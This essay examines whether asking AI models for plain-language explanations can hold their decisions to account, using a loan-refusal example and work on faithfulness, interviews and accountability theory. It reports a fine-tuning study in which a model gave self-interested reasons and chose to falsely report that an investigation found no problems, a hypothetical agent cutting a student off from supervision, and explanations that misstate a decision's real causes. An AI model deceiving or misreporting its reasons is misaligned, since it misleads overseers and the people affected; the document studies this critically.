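# Natural-language explanation as a route to accountability for AI decisions

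## The proposal and the argument behind it

A predictive model is a computer program that uses patterns in past cases to estimate the outcome of a new one. Banks use such models to predict who will repay a loan, and hospitals use them to predict who is likely to fall ill. The most accurate models tend to be too complicated for anyone to tell why they gave a particular result. One proposed remedy, borrowed from ordinary working life, is to let people ask the model why in plain language and hold it accountable for its answers.

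When a bank's model rejects a loan application, the loan officer might ask why and receive the answer "income too low for the amount". This would probably be enough if it came from a colleague, because the reason is familiar and short enough to pass on to the applicant, and the officer would know how to press for more if the applicant objected.

If the sentence came from a model, the officer would need to know much more before treating it as an account of the decision. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a credit-scoring system in which income, loan amount and the loan as a share of income are three separate inputs, and "income too low for the amount" could refer to any of them. To check whether income made a difference, the officer could look for a counterfactual, a version of the case with something changed, such as a higher salary or a smaller loan.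 If the model refuses those versions too, the stated reason begins to look doubtful. The officer would also want to know which program wrote the explanation, since it may not be the one that made the decision. And if the reason turns out to be wrong, someone at the bank has to be able to reopen the application.

### What counts as a reason

Strictly speaking, an explanation states what led to a decision, while a justification states why the decision was right, whether or not those reasons led to it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) makes much the same distinction. Suppose the bank caps loans at half of annual income and the application exceeds the cap, but the model contains no such rule and refused the loan because the applicant rents a flat. "Income too low for the amount" would then justify the refusal without explaining it.

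Explanations vary in faithfulness, which is how accurately they reflect what produced the decision, and in plausibility, which is how convincing people find them. Plausibility depends partly on the audience. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson but not a doctor. Faithfulness does not depend on the audience, but it is harder to observe. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) point out in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that nobody has a set of explanations known to be true against which to compare a model's explanations.

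Natural-language explanations of predictive models are usually built from feature attributions, which score how much each input, such as income or age, contributed to a prediction. LIME, one common method, varies the applicant's details many times, records how the prediction changes, fits a weighted sum to the results, and uses the weights as scores. SHAP, the other common method, divides the difference between the applicant's prediction and an average prediction among the inputs. Each input's score is the amount the prediction changes when that input is added, averaged over different orders of adding the inputs.

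Either way, the result is a row of signed numbers. Pratama and Tseng say that neither loan officers nor applicants read such a row, which is why there is interest in turning the numbers into sentences. However they are worded, the numbers describe only how the model uses its inputs, not what determined those inputs. In Pratama and Tseng's system, an applicant's past default ranked sixteenth out of seventeen inputs. They think this is because the lender's internal loan grade already reflected that information. A refusal letter based on the numbers would therefore leave out past defaults, even though they had helped set the grade.

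### Two ways to produce the same sentence

"Income too low for the amount" can reach the officer by two quite different routes.

One route is to let a predictive model make the decision and have a separate system, called a dialogue interface, answer questions about it in ordinary language using computed explanations. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) built one, described in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, and tested how accurately it interpreted questions about several datasets, including a set of German credit records. When a loan officer asks why the model made a prediction, a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text) translates the question into a formal command, roughly "select this application and explain the prediction". The system then uses variants of LIME and SHAP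 to compute several feature attributions, which rank the inputs by their influence on the prediction. It tests how faithful each attribution is to the model by changing the top-ranked inputs and measuring how far the prediction moves, then inserts the best-scoring one into a prewritten template.

Such a system would give the officer a drier answer than the sentence in the example, something like a ranking of factors with income and loan amount at the top. The ranking wouldn't show that the income was too low. To learn that, the officer would have to follow up, for instance by asking what the model would predict at a higher income, which the system can also compute. The language model only translates the question. Slack and colleagues preferred templates for the reply because freely generated text might contain things the system had made up.

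Other designs also let a language model write the reply. Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the estimated risk, the applicant's details, the four inputs with the largest combined LIME and SHAP scores, and general information about the predictive model, and told it to write two or three sentences. One of their cases resembles the loan in the example. A 34-year-old earning $92,000 wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture, and the predictive model estimated a 94% chance of default. The language model's explanation attributed the risk partly to the applicant's income, age and stated purpose, although all three had scores that lowered it. The explanation didn't mention the size of the loan, which had by far the largest score.

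An officer reading that text would have had little reason to doubt it, since a loan equal to a year's income sounds like too much. Pratama and Tseng say that a single case can't establish a failure rate, and a model of 2.7 billion parameters is tiny by current standards. But the case does show that the scores and the sentence can disagree, because they come from different programs.

*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* has a name for the job Pratama and Tseng's language model was doing.

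That 2026 study of credit-risk models calls it the translator, and distinguishes it from the autonomous explainer, a language model that also explains another model's decision but has to work out which inputs mattered without seeing any scores.

The other route has no separate predictive model. A language model reads the application, makes the judgement and supplies the reason. A model's own statement of why it gave an answer or took an action is called a self-explanation. AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, set up three language models this way with records from the American lending platform LendingClub. Their prompt listed the facts of one application and asked for an estimated probability that the borrower would repay in full, followed by a brief explanation in a second field. A bank working this way would refuse applications whose probability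 fell below a set cut-off, and "income too low for the amount" would be the text in the explanation field.

A language model writes its reply from beginning to end, and the number field comes before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have contributed to the number. In a chain of thought, the text a language model writes while working towards an answer, the reasons come first and may influence the decision, though their position alone does not show that they do.

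An auditor can check a sentence from a dialogue interface against the scores behind it. A self-explanation comes with no such record because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues put it, the same process generates both the prediction and the explanation. Someone has to produce the record separately. AlMarri and colleagues computed SHAP scores for the language models themselves, which took about 440 model runs per application, and treated the self-explanations as "unverified rationales" until they had compared the two.

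### From an interview study to a textbook

The wording of the proposal comes from *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues, 2022), which draws on interviews with 26 doctors and policy researchers. The policy researchers worked with models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. The paper concludes that such experts want to treat a model as "another colleague" that they can hold accountable by asking why it made a particular decision. It later uses "accountable", in quotation marks, more narrowly, to mean that anyone can query the model for a justification. By the textbook definition, a justification need not describe how the decision was made. Nothing suggests that Lakkaraju and colleagues had this distinction in mind, but their wording leaves open whether the model should give a justification or an account of how it reached the decision.

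The system Lakkaraju and colleagues design also doesn't quite fit the picture of the model as a colleague. The experts looked forward to asking a model "why did you make this decision?". The design has one part to interpret the question, another to compute explanations, another to word the reply, and a screen to show it all. In the sample conversation, about lung cancer, the system refers to the model in the third person, saying that the model rated these patients as high risk mostly because they smoked. This is less like a colleague defending a decision than a well-informed person reporting someone else's. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that attribution methods can give different results on a second run, that a slight change to a case can change its explanation a great deal, and that people's questions are often vague.

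A year later, Mucsányi and colleagues repeated the sentence about accountability almost word for word in a textbook. They added an example in which hedge fund staff work alongside a virtual analyst and ask it why it bought or sold a stock, so the model itself explains its decisions. They caution that there were few interviewees and that the quotations illustrating their wishes are imaginary.

Herrewijnen and colleagues have since extended this idea to language models that make decisions on their own. They argue that self-explanations could help developers, regulators and the people affected understand and contest these decisions. They add that self-explanations alone are not enough when the stakes are high and no human is involved.

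### The argument in five premises

None of these works lays its reasoning out step by step. Doing so takes five premises.

1. Holding a decision-maker to account means demanding its reasons, questioning them and acting on the answers.
2. People can put questions to a system that converses, and it will answer.
3. Its answers state what led to the decision.
4. The person asking can tell a good answer from a bad one.
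5. A bad answer has consequences for someone able to put things right.

If all five hold, questioning a model in ordinary language is a way to hold it, or the people who run it, to account.

Premise (1) is a claim about accountability, a relation in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. The forum is whoever is owed the account, which could be the loan officer, the applicant, the bank's regulator or a court. Premise (2) is about what the systems can do, and it requires more than a single reply. An officer who is told "income too low for the amount" must be able to ask "would a smaller loan have been approved?" and get an answer to that question.

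Premise (3) requires explanations to be faithful, which means something different for each arrangement. For a dialogue interface, the scores have to reflect the model and the sentence has to reflect the scores. In the case of the $92,000 loan, the sentence did not match the scores, whether or not the scores reflected the model. For a self-explanation, the sentence has to reflect the language model's processing directly.

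How much accountability depends on premise (3) is open to dispute. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people should treat self-explanations as arguments to weigh rather than as reports of how the model reasoned. An officer could then check the income and the amount against the bank's lending rules and decide whether the refusal was right, regardless of how the model reached it. That would be enough to correct a single bad refusal, but it would not reveal that the model was rejecting people because they rent and giving other reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues seem to recognize this problem, since they also write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

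Premise (4) concerns the person hearing the answer rather than the answer itself. With experience in lending, the officer can judge whether low income is a good reason to refuse a loan, but may need other evidence to determine whether it was why this model refused the loan.

The "someone" in premise (5) could be the developer who has to repair the model or the manager who has to reverse the refusal, so the premise does not require the model itself to suffer anything. Lakkaraju and colleagues describe a milder consequence, in which the expert hears the reasons and decides whether to trust the model. That may change nothing for the applicant, because an officer can recognise a bad answer and stop trusting the model but still have no authority to reopen the file.

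## Why decision-makers ask for conversation

Lakkaraju and colleagues identified the wish to treat a model as a colleague through 26 half-hour interviews with people who already used model explanations at work. Fourteen were doctors who also do research, working with models that diagnose diseases ranging from diabetes to rare cancers, and the other twelve were the policy researchers. Sixteen had used explanation tools for more than a year, and the other ten for roughly six months to a year.

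All 26 had used methods such as LIME and SHAP in much the same way, looking at the five to eight most influential inputs for each prediction that interested them. Twenty-one also checked the direction of certain inputs, such as whether an applicant's salary counted for or against a loan. All of them liked getting some understanding of deep learning models, the many-layered neural networks whose workings are especially hard to follow. But it bothered them that the tool produced one explanation and then stopped.

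| View | Participants out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Disliked being unable to converse with an explanation | 25 |
| Disliked being unable to follow up on an explanation | 24 |
| Disliked not knowing how accurate an explanation was | 24 |
| Disliked being unable to ask their own questions | 23 |
| Wanted a dialogue system to spare them learning and writing commands | 24 |
| Wanted it to state how accurate its explanations were | 24 |
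| Wanted it to remember the conversation and take follow-up questions | 23 |
| Wanted answers in real time | 21 |
| Wanted it to choose the explanation method | 17 |

These people wanted conversation partly so they wouldn't have to write and debug code for each explanation. Fewer wanted the system to choose the explanation method as well, although most knew too little to choose well themselves. Eleven said they understood the technical details of LIME, and nobody understood the inner workings of any other method, including SHAP. Lakkaraju and colleagues warn that methods of the same kind often give different results, so whoever picks the method can affect which reason the user hears.

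Many participants pictured the dialogue as much like asking a fellow practitioner why they had made a diagnosis or judged a loan to be risky. Lakkaraju and colleagues don't say how many, though they give numbers for nearly everything else. None of the participants quoted in their findings mentions accountability. Those participants talk about their frustration with single explanations, doubts about whether the explanations are correct, and excitement about a free-flowing dialogue. Lakkaraju and colleagues themselves seem to have made the step from asking a model why it decided something to holding it accountable.

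The researchers turned the participants' wishes and their own views into five principles for designers. A system should interact appropriately, understanding a series of requests and matching each to a suitable explanation. It should respond appropriately, with informative answers that fit the situation. It should calibrate its responses properly, giving a reliable indication of how much confidence each explanation deserves. It should reduce the overhead of explanation by requiring little or no code. And it should consider context, interpreting each question in light of the conversation so far.

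A later exchange in their sample conversation about lung cancer shows how this might work. The user is surprised that living in a city matters so much in the model's predictions. The system changes that input and reports that this can flip the prediction for 4 of the 15 patients in the group. It calls this a significant effect, but the other eleven would apparently keep the same prediction wherever they lived. A chart of importance scores would not have shown either number, so the follow-up gives the user a way to judge the first answer.

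### How much weight the interviews can bear

The paper gives both 24 and 25 as the number of participants who wanted dialogue, probably because of the order of the questions. When the interviewers asked what else explanations should offer, 24 people brought up dialogue themselves. The interviewers then asked the other two directly whether they would prefer a single explanation or a dialogue, and one presumably chose dialogue.

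A striking number of people raised the same idea unprompted. But in their description of the method, Lakkaraju and colleagues don't say how they recruited the participants or what they told them about the study beforehand. The direct question also left out other possibilities, such as menus and sliders that would let users explore a prediction without typing.

The participants were also imagining a system rather than reporting on one they had used. One said they couldn't wait for the day when explanation tools worked like a free-flowing dialogue. Such enthusiasm shows that people are dissatisfied with their current tools, but it is weak evidence that they would use a conversational one or make better decisions with it. The ratings people gave TalkToModel after trying it are better evidence of whether they would use such a tool.

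The participants were researchers who worked with explanations regularly, and their needs may differ from those of a loan officer with a queue of applications. The sample included no patients or loan applicants, who are often owed an explanation of a decision.

The demand for accuracy deserves as much attention as the demand for conversation, because 24 of the 26 participants made it, only one fewer than asked for conversation. "I don't know anything about how correct the explanation is!" said one, who worried about both using a wrong explanation and ignoring a right one. Accuracy in the participants' sense is close to faithfulness. A dialogue can report a measure of faithfulness, but something else has to produce it, so a system that conversed well without such a measure would not resolve their complaint. Lakkaraju and colleagues acknowledge that few such measures exist. They mention a version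 of LIME that attaches confidence values to its explanations of individual predictions, and say that other kinds of explanation need a lot more work.

### Why people explain things in conversation

The wish for dialogue is worth taking seriously for reasons that don't depend on these interviews. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. He argues that explanations are contrastive, selected and social, and that researchers who build explanation tools mostly rely on their own intuitions instead of this work.

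Explanations are contrastive, meaning that people usually ask why one thing happened instead of another. Miller calls the alternative the foil, and people often leave it unstated. A loan officer who asks why the model refused an application may want to know why it didn't approve the loan, why it wouldn't approve a smaller one, or why it approved a similar applicant the day before. Each question could have a different answer. SHAP compares the model's output with an average prediction, which may not be the comparison the officer had in mind. In a conversation, the officer can say which comparison matters.

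Miller illustrates this with an imaginary system that identifies insects and spiders in pictures. A user asks why it labelled an image as a spider instead of a beetle, and it replies that the animal has eight legs, whereas beetles have six. The user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the system answers that it only classifies arthropods. The user could not have learned this from a list of important features, because it concerns which answers the system could give.

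People expect an explanation to select one or two causes, not list them all. Extra information can make the relevant facts less influential. Miller describes an experiment by the psychologists Tetlock and Boettger in which people predicted a student's grades after learning that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the experimenters added irrelevant facts about him, people made less extreme predictions, apparently because they assumed that anything they were told must be relevant. The effect disappeared in a later experiment when people learned that the facts were chosen at random. Similarly, a row of seventeen scores might weaken the impression made by the two or three that matter.

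Explanation is social in that people fit it to what the listener already knows. In another experiment Miller describes, participants read a police report about George, who had assaulted someone at school, and then explained the assault to a partner. They chose different causes depending on whether they believed the partner already knew about George or about the circumstances of the fight. A loan officer and an applicant would also need different explanations of the same refusal, and a system can't tell what either knows without some kind of exchange.

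Miller says explicitly that none of this has to happen in words. He suggests that someone could ask a question by selecting part of an image and get a picture in reply. His review therefore supports interaction more strongly than it supports chat. Most of the complaints in the 2022 interviews were also about interaction, and well-designed controls could address some of them. Ordinary language has the advantage of letting people ask questions the designer didn't foresee, though the system still needs a way to work out the answers.

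Miller's account also has a drawback for accountability. He follows the psychologist Denis Hilton in dividing explanation into two stages, working out the cause and then conveying it to someone. Conversation belongs mainly to the second stage, and people can convey a mistaken cause very well. Miller suggests that designers who want to build trust might give simplicity and coherence as much weight as how likely an explanation is to be true, or more. That could help people accept a system, but it would be a poor rule for a bank that has to find out why its model refused someone, because the explanation people accept most readily may be wrong.

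The variety of questions people might ask is another argument for dialogue. Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled a bank of typical questions users might ask an AI system and used it in interviews with 20 designers of AI products. (This is Sarah Miller, not the author of the review.) One question in the bank is which features of a case determined the system's prediction, and another is what kinds of mistakes the system is likely to make. Feature attributions can answer the first but help little with the second, which requires a record of the system's errors. Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, later matched typical questions to techniques that could answer them and tried the approach on a tool for predicting adverse events in healthcare.

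The question bank started from what existing algorithms could explain, and the people interviewed about it were designers. It covers the range of possible questions well, but it doesn't show how often a doctor or loan officer would ask each one. Lakkaraju and colleagues presented their interviews with decision-makers as a way to fill this gap.

### What clinicians have said since

Later interviews with clinicians give less reason to think they want to talk to a model. For *Clinicians' Voice*, Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024) interviewed eleven clinicians in the Netherlands, from fields including general practice, surgery and oncology, and showed them feature scores, counterfactuals and a model made of short rules. The clinicians tended to prefer the scores, which they could take in at a glance, although some doubted that a complex decision could be that simple. They also preferred visual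 explanations, partly because pictures avoid language barriers.

The three options did not include dialogue, so these clinicians did not reject it. Besides explanations, they asked to see how certain the model was, and about half wanted to know how its developers had trained and tested it. A third said that trust follows automatically once a device has passed testing and been approved, much as doctors trust laboratory equipment without knowing how it works.

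Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, found something similar among seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care. In interviews in 2024, the researchers showed them a prototype that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Two explanation methods each listed the three main factors behind every warning. For one patient, the top factor from one method matched the vital sign that had triggered the alarm, but none of the other method's factors did. This didn't trouble the clinicians much as long as the warning was right. Six of the fourteen said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. A senior nurse said she would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was poor, because it was up to the staff to find out what was wrong.

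This tolerance may not extend very far. Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which the predictions were correct, so the interviews can't show how clinicians would respond to a convincing explanation of a false alarm. None of the fourteen reported experience with AI-driven decision support, so they too were partly imagining how they would use it.

Half of them wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less as clinicians gain experience of its performance. Miller had predicted that people would need fewer explanations as they got used to a system. Both points concern everyday trust, but even a tool with an excellent record can make a decision that someone later needs to question.

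The difference from the 2022 interviews may be due to who was asked. Lakkaraju and colleagues spoke to researchers whose work involved understanding models, so a wrong explanation could mislead them directly. Intensive care staff can treat an explanation as a hint about where to look and then examine the patient. A loan officer can't check an explanation this way, because nothing at the time of the application shows whether the applicant would repay.

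In the most recent of these studies, *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez (2026) surveyed 41 healthcare professionals and interviewed six. Respondents ranked clinical validation (evidence that a system works in medical practice) and the handling of bias above explainability as reasons to trust an AI system. They still wanted explanations to support their own reasoning in every clinical situation, not only when they disagreed with the system. They cared more about whether an explanation rested on medical evidence and agreed with clinical protocols than about whether it was clear or simple. Cadena-Yanez and colleagues caution that recruiting by email may have attracted people already interested in AI, and that the sample came mostly from Navarra in Spain.

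People can reasonably put validation first and still want reasons. Validation can measure how often a tool is right across many patients, but a doctor or patient questioning one decision needs to know whether it was right in that case.

### Explaining or arguing

Clinicians who want an explanation to rest on medical evidence may be asking for a justification. Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues (2024) make this case in general terms in *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine*. In the philosopher Douglas Walton's model of explanatory dialogue, the purpose is for someone who understands a matter to pass that understanding on to someone who is puzzled by it. They argue that this model is usually wrong for a doctor questioning a diagnostic AI system.

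Their example is a 32-year-old woman with dark urine, a high fever and a dry cough. The system diagnoses a form of anaemia in which the immune system destroys red blood cells, and links it to a respiratory infection. The doctor asks why it couldn't be acute leukaemia, and the system replies that leukaemia would not account for some of the blood results. The system began by explaining the symptoms, but once the doctor raises leukaemia it is defending a diagnosis. The doctor's question is still contrastive in Miller's sense, but its purpose is now to find out whether the diagnosis is right.

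Bodlović and colleagues take understanding to include the ability to reason correctly about similar cases. The doctor doesn't need most of that ability here. For example, she doesn't need to know how the diagnosis would change if the patient had once been addicted to drugs, because the patient never was. They accept that some reasoning of this kind is useful, such as working out which symptoms leukaemia would have caused in order to rule it out, but they regard it as a means of reaching the right diagnosis. Their claim is only about the usual aim of these exchanges, and they don't deny that explanation takes place in them. It also rests on a constructed dialogue, not on observations of doctors using such a system.

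One of their examples shows how accountability might require more. They imagine a system that diagnoses one patient correctly but would get every other set of symptoms wrong. They say the doctor might find this irrelevant because she is interested in the patient in front of her. The hospital could hardly agree, since it will use the system on the next patient too.

Even the doctor needs to know something about how the system reached its answer. Bodlović and colleagues point out that if its diagnosis conflicts with hers, she has to find out whether it took her evidence into account before she can decide which diagnosis to reject. The system could give excellent medical arguments for anaemia without telling her whether it had considered her evidence.

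## What it means to hold a decision-maker to account

According to premise (1), holding a decision-maker to account means demanding its reasons, questioning them and acting on the answers. People often use "accountability" more loosely. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complains that the term has become a dustbin for good intentions, covering transparency, fairness, efficiency and good behaviour in general. It is hard to tell whether an official is accountable in that sense, because people disagree about what counts as behaving well.

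He later called the loose sense "accountability as a virtue" and the strict sense "accountability as a mechanism" in *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010). A bank could have the virtue without the mechanism if its staff were open with every applicant but nobody could make them explain a refusal.

The 2007 article is about the mechanism. The definition given with premise (1), which describes accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, closely follows that article. Bovens had European officials in mind, but each part of the definition also applies to the refused loan.

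### The definition applied to the loan

The actor can be a person or an organisation. When a bank's model refuses a loan, the actor could be the bank, the manager who set the cut-off, the developers who trained the model or the officer who sent the letter. Outsiders often can't tell who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. They can hold the whole organisation to account, start with the person at the top, pick any member, or judge each person by their own contribution. Bovens thinks the last option is the most morally satisfactory, but courts and regulators often choose the organisation because they then don't have to find out who did what.

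The forum is a particular person or body, not the public at large, and different forums would want to know different things about the same loan decision. The applicant may ask what would have to change for the bank to approve the loan, while the regulator may ask whether the model refuses too many people who rent. "Income too low for the amount" is a poor answer to the regulator's question, even if it is true.

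The actor must also be under an obligation, so it can't choose whether to give an account or what to put in it. The obligation may be informal, and Bovens allows an actor to impose it on itself, as with a voluntary audit. A bank that adds a chat window to its website as a courtesy, and can remove it when the questions become awkward, has hardly imposed an obligation on itself.

The account can include data about procedures and results. When something has gone wrong, it usually has to include explanations and justifications too. For the loan, the bank would have to say what led to the refusal and why refusing was right.

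The forum can then question whether the information is adequate or whether the conduct was legitimate. A loan applicant who asks "Would a smaller loan have been approved?" is testing the information, and a dialogue interface may be able to answer. If the applicant asks "Why should it matter that I rent?", they are challenging the bank's policy. A program might also reply to that, but only someone with authority over lending can defend the policy or abandon it.

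Finally, the forum passes judgement and the actor may face consequences. Bovens says the possibility of sanctions separates being held to account from merely providing information, even if nobody ever imposes one. He prefers the word "consequences" because some effective forums, such as ombudsmen, often have no formal power to punish. A consequence can be a fine, a ruined reputation or a veto, so letting a supervisor overturn the refusal would count.

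Bovens acknowledges that some scholars would call a relationship accountable if the actor only had to report, justify and debate its conduct, even if it could face no consequences. His stricter view seems right for the loan, since an applicant who wins the debate but still doesn't get the loan has gained very little.

Accountability in this sense looks back at what an actor has done. Bovens distinguishes it from control, which includes orders and rules given in advance. But he adds that accountability also affects future conduct, because people who expect awkward questions adjust what they do. The prospect of a regulator's questions might make the people building the next version of a credit model more careful, but it has no effect on a model whose weights are already fixed.

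### From officials to AI systems

Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same idea to AI. A forum must be able to request information about an agent's actions, discuss it with the agent, and sanction the agent. "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability," Kun writes. He illustrates these requirements with Magna Carta, which in 1215 let the English barons elect twenty-five of their number to watch over the king. Any four of them could confront him with an offence and demand redress, backed by the threat of force.

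He isn't entirely consistent about who the agent is. At one point he complains that people cannot question or sanction today's AI, as though the AI ought to answer for itself. But when he describes a working mechanism, the forum questions "a responsible party", such as the developer, about the AI, and the sanctions lead to changes in the AI. The second version is easier to make sense of, because a fine can motivate a company to retrain its model but can't motivate the model itself.

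Kun's example of accountability done well is an audit of pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screened job candidates. Pymetrics tested its models against a rule of thumb in American employment guidelines that no group's hiring rate should fall below 80% of the most successful group's. In 2020 outside researchers examined whether the company had implemented the test correctly, whether it had misused demographic data in training, and whether an attacker or a careless employee could produce an unfair model. The company passed the audit. Its staff had helped the researchers with the code, and it would have had 30 days to fix any problem before they published.

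The researchers got their answers from people and code, not by asking the models to explain rejections. Kun notes that the researchers reached their judgement without debating it with pymetrics, and that publication was the only sanction. Since the company agreed to the audit, this is a fairly mild case of holding a decision-maker to account.

His example of failure is the school district in Houston, Texas, which used a proprietary algorithm to estimate how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' test results. The district relied on these scores in decisions about dismissals and pay, but neither it nor the teachers could find out how the software calculated them. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district introduced the system. The district had an obvious duty to answer for its decisions, but the system it had bought left it unable to do so.

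### How much the 2022 proposal covers

When Lakkaraju and colleagues call models "accountable" because "anyone can query them for a justification behind decisions", they mean much less than Bovens does.

| Part of Bovens's definition | What the 2022 wording offers |
|---|---|
| An actor and a forum | The model takes the actor's place, and "anyone" can ask |
| An obligation to answer | None |
| Explanation and justification | A justification, which may or may not explain the decision |
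| Questions from the forum | Yes |
| Judgement by the forum | Not mentioned |
| Consequences for the actor | None |

If anyone can ask a decision-maker for an answer, nobody in particular is owed one. Bovens similarly considers transparency necessary but insufficient for accountability, because publishing information doesn't guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise it.

The rest of the 2022 paper allows for one mild consequence, that experts may stop trusting the model. Kun discusses a similar arrangement, in which developers release AI products freely and customers punish the developers of bad ones by going elsewhere. He compares it to a king telling his barons that they can leave England if they think he plunders too much. The comparison applies even more strongly to the loan applicant, who didn't choose the bank's model and can't stop using it.

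Premise (1) is therefore sound if "acting on the answers" includes the power to change the decision or penalize someone for it, but the premise also needs to include an obligation to answer. A conversational system can supply the questions and some of the account, and the rest depends on arrangements between people.

### Whether a model can answer for anything

Bovens links the forum's right to ask questions with answerability, which moral philosophers have examined more closely. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) draws on Angela Smith's view that people are answerable for a thought, feeling or action if it makes sense to ask them for their justifying reasons for it. Even a good reason seems not to count if the person thought of it afterwards, because they didn't act on it.

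A person can be answerable for a decision without being to blame for it. A loan officer who has to answer for a refusal may be able to justify it by showing that it wasn't wrong. Or the officer may admit that the refusal was wrong but offer the excuse that nobody could reasonably have known.

David Shoemaker's account is more demanding. He thinks people are answerable for a harm only if it reflects their judgement, so that it would be fitting for them to reconsider and change how they make such decisions. They must also have had a chance in the situation to respond to the reasons against what they did.

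A conventional credit model doesn't meet either description. Income affects its output, but the model has no view about whether income ought to matter. A language model is a harder case because it can list considerations, reply to objections and admit a mistake. But if an officer persuades it that renting a flat is no reason to refuse a loan, it will still treat the next applicant as before unless someone changes its instructions or retrains it. Baum and colleagues observe something similar about delegating work. A manager can ask a subordinate "do you see why this matters?" and correct a misunderstanding in conversation, but nothing guarantees that talking to an AI agent will change its dispositions.

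Others deny that a machine could give an account in the relevant sense. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, define automation as a human handing a task to a system, and treat only the human as capable of accountability, at least until machines have something like human agency. They divide answerability into two parts, one party's ability and willingness to reveal its reasons and the other party's entitlement to request them. A chatbot might imitate the first part, but improving the chatbot would not create the second, which is a relationship between people or institutions.

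A model can also respond to reasons in a weaker sense, which Baum and colleagues call "tracking". A system tracks the relevant reasons of the people in charge if it would have behaved differently had those reasons been different. If the bank's reason for refusing large loans is that borrowers can't repay them, a model that refuses people because they rent fails to track it. The bank could find this out by testing the model, whether or not the model has any reasons of its own.

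If the model can't answer for a decision, a person may still have to. But the people involved may not have foreseen the harm, and then Shoemaker's account seems to leave nobody answerable. Maximilian Kiener, one of Baum's co-authors, replies that people can have an opportunity to take precautions long before they can foresee a particular harm. Someone whose role is to guard against a kind of harm has that opportunity and remains answerable even if they did everything right.

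Baum and colleagues apply this to a research leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence and gradually cuts a student off from supervision by declining meetings. She didn't see each refusal, but she set the terms the agent worked under, so the student is entitled to demand an answer from her, even though she can't reconstruct how the agent weighed the requests. If the agent failed to follow reasonable instructions, its provider is answerable too, and neither party's responsibility reduces the other's.

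Applying this rule to the bank would be attractive. An applicant would be owed an answer even when the bank couldn't work out what its model had done, and the bank couldn't avoid responsibility by blaming the company that sold it. But Baum and colleagues offer a theory of moral responsibility and leave open who should pay compensation.

### The model as a stand-in

A compromise is to let the model explain a decision but hold people responsible for it. Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, accept that a model is neither a moral agent nor a legal person, but propose treating it as a "proxy actor". Investigators would read its stated reasons as testimony and use them to trace a harmful choice back to the people who selected its training data, adjusted the model or wrote its instructions.

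Researchers tested part of this idea on three fairly small models, LLaMA, Qwen and Pixtral. They made two versions of each by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a narrow set of examples. One version learned everyday rules about fairness and cheating from a public dataset that draws on Reddit discussions. The other learned contrasting rules that another language model had written. The researchers then gave the models dilemmas, such as whether to leak evidence that an employer had hired an unqualified candidate through favouritism. Two of the researchers sorted the models' reasons into types without knowing which version had given them.

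The original LLaMA cited rules or professional boundaries in 40% of the sampled answers and moral principles in another 40%. After training on the contrasting rules, it gave self-interested reasons in 85%. In one case it chose to say that an investigation had found no problems, to protect the company's reputation. Instructions at the start of the conversation had just as large an effect. Instructions favouring honesty and fairness made every version of LLaMA cite moral principles every time, while opposite instructions made even the original model give self-interested reasons in 85% of answers.

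The results for the other models were less clear. Qwen still gave mostly moral reasons after training on the contrasting rules, and Pixtral often produced incoherent text. The percentages for LLaMA also come from about 20 answers for each combination of version and instructions. Nguyen and colleagues say that their training sets differed in length and style as well as in their rules, which makes it harder to tell what caused the changes. They also seem inconsistent about which choice is safe, associating safety with keeping the secret when they describe the dilemmas but with revealing it when they report the results. The shift in the reasons is therefore more informative than the labels of harm.

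That shift shows how much the people behind a model influence its output, which is a good reason to question them. It gives less support for treating that output as testimony, because if a short instruction can make every stated reason sound principled, whoever deploys the model has a great deal of control over the evidence.

Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's rationale may not describe how it made its choice, but they argue, citing Bovens, that a forum judges the explanation it receives, not the process behind it. But Bovens also says the forum can question whether the information is adequate, and a regulator who suspected a bank of inventing its reasons would be unlikely to rely on the refusal letter alone. Nguyen and colleagues themselves point out that a clear and consistent justification for a harmful act is harder to contest than a muddled one.

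Maranke Wieringa assigns the roles more simply. *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability*, a study of a Dutch legal case about a government algorithm, quotes Wieringa's 2020 definition, in which an algorithmic system is the topic of the explanation or justification. Nguyen and colleagues summarise Wieringa's framework as making several actors answerable for a system's design, use and outcomes. On this view, the model's own statements are one piece of evidence among others.

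### The human standard of explanation

If we treat a model as a colleague, we might ask it for the same explanations people expect from each other. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), written by lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, similarly recommends that, for now, AI systems should have to explain a decision wherever the law would require a human to.

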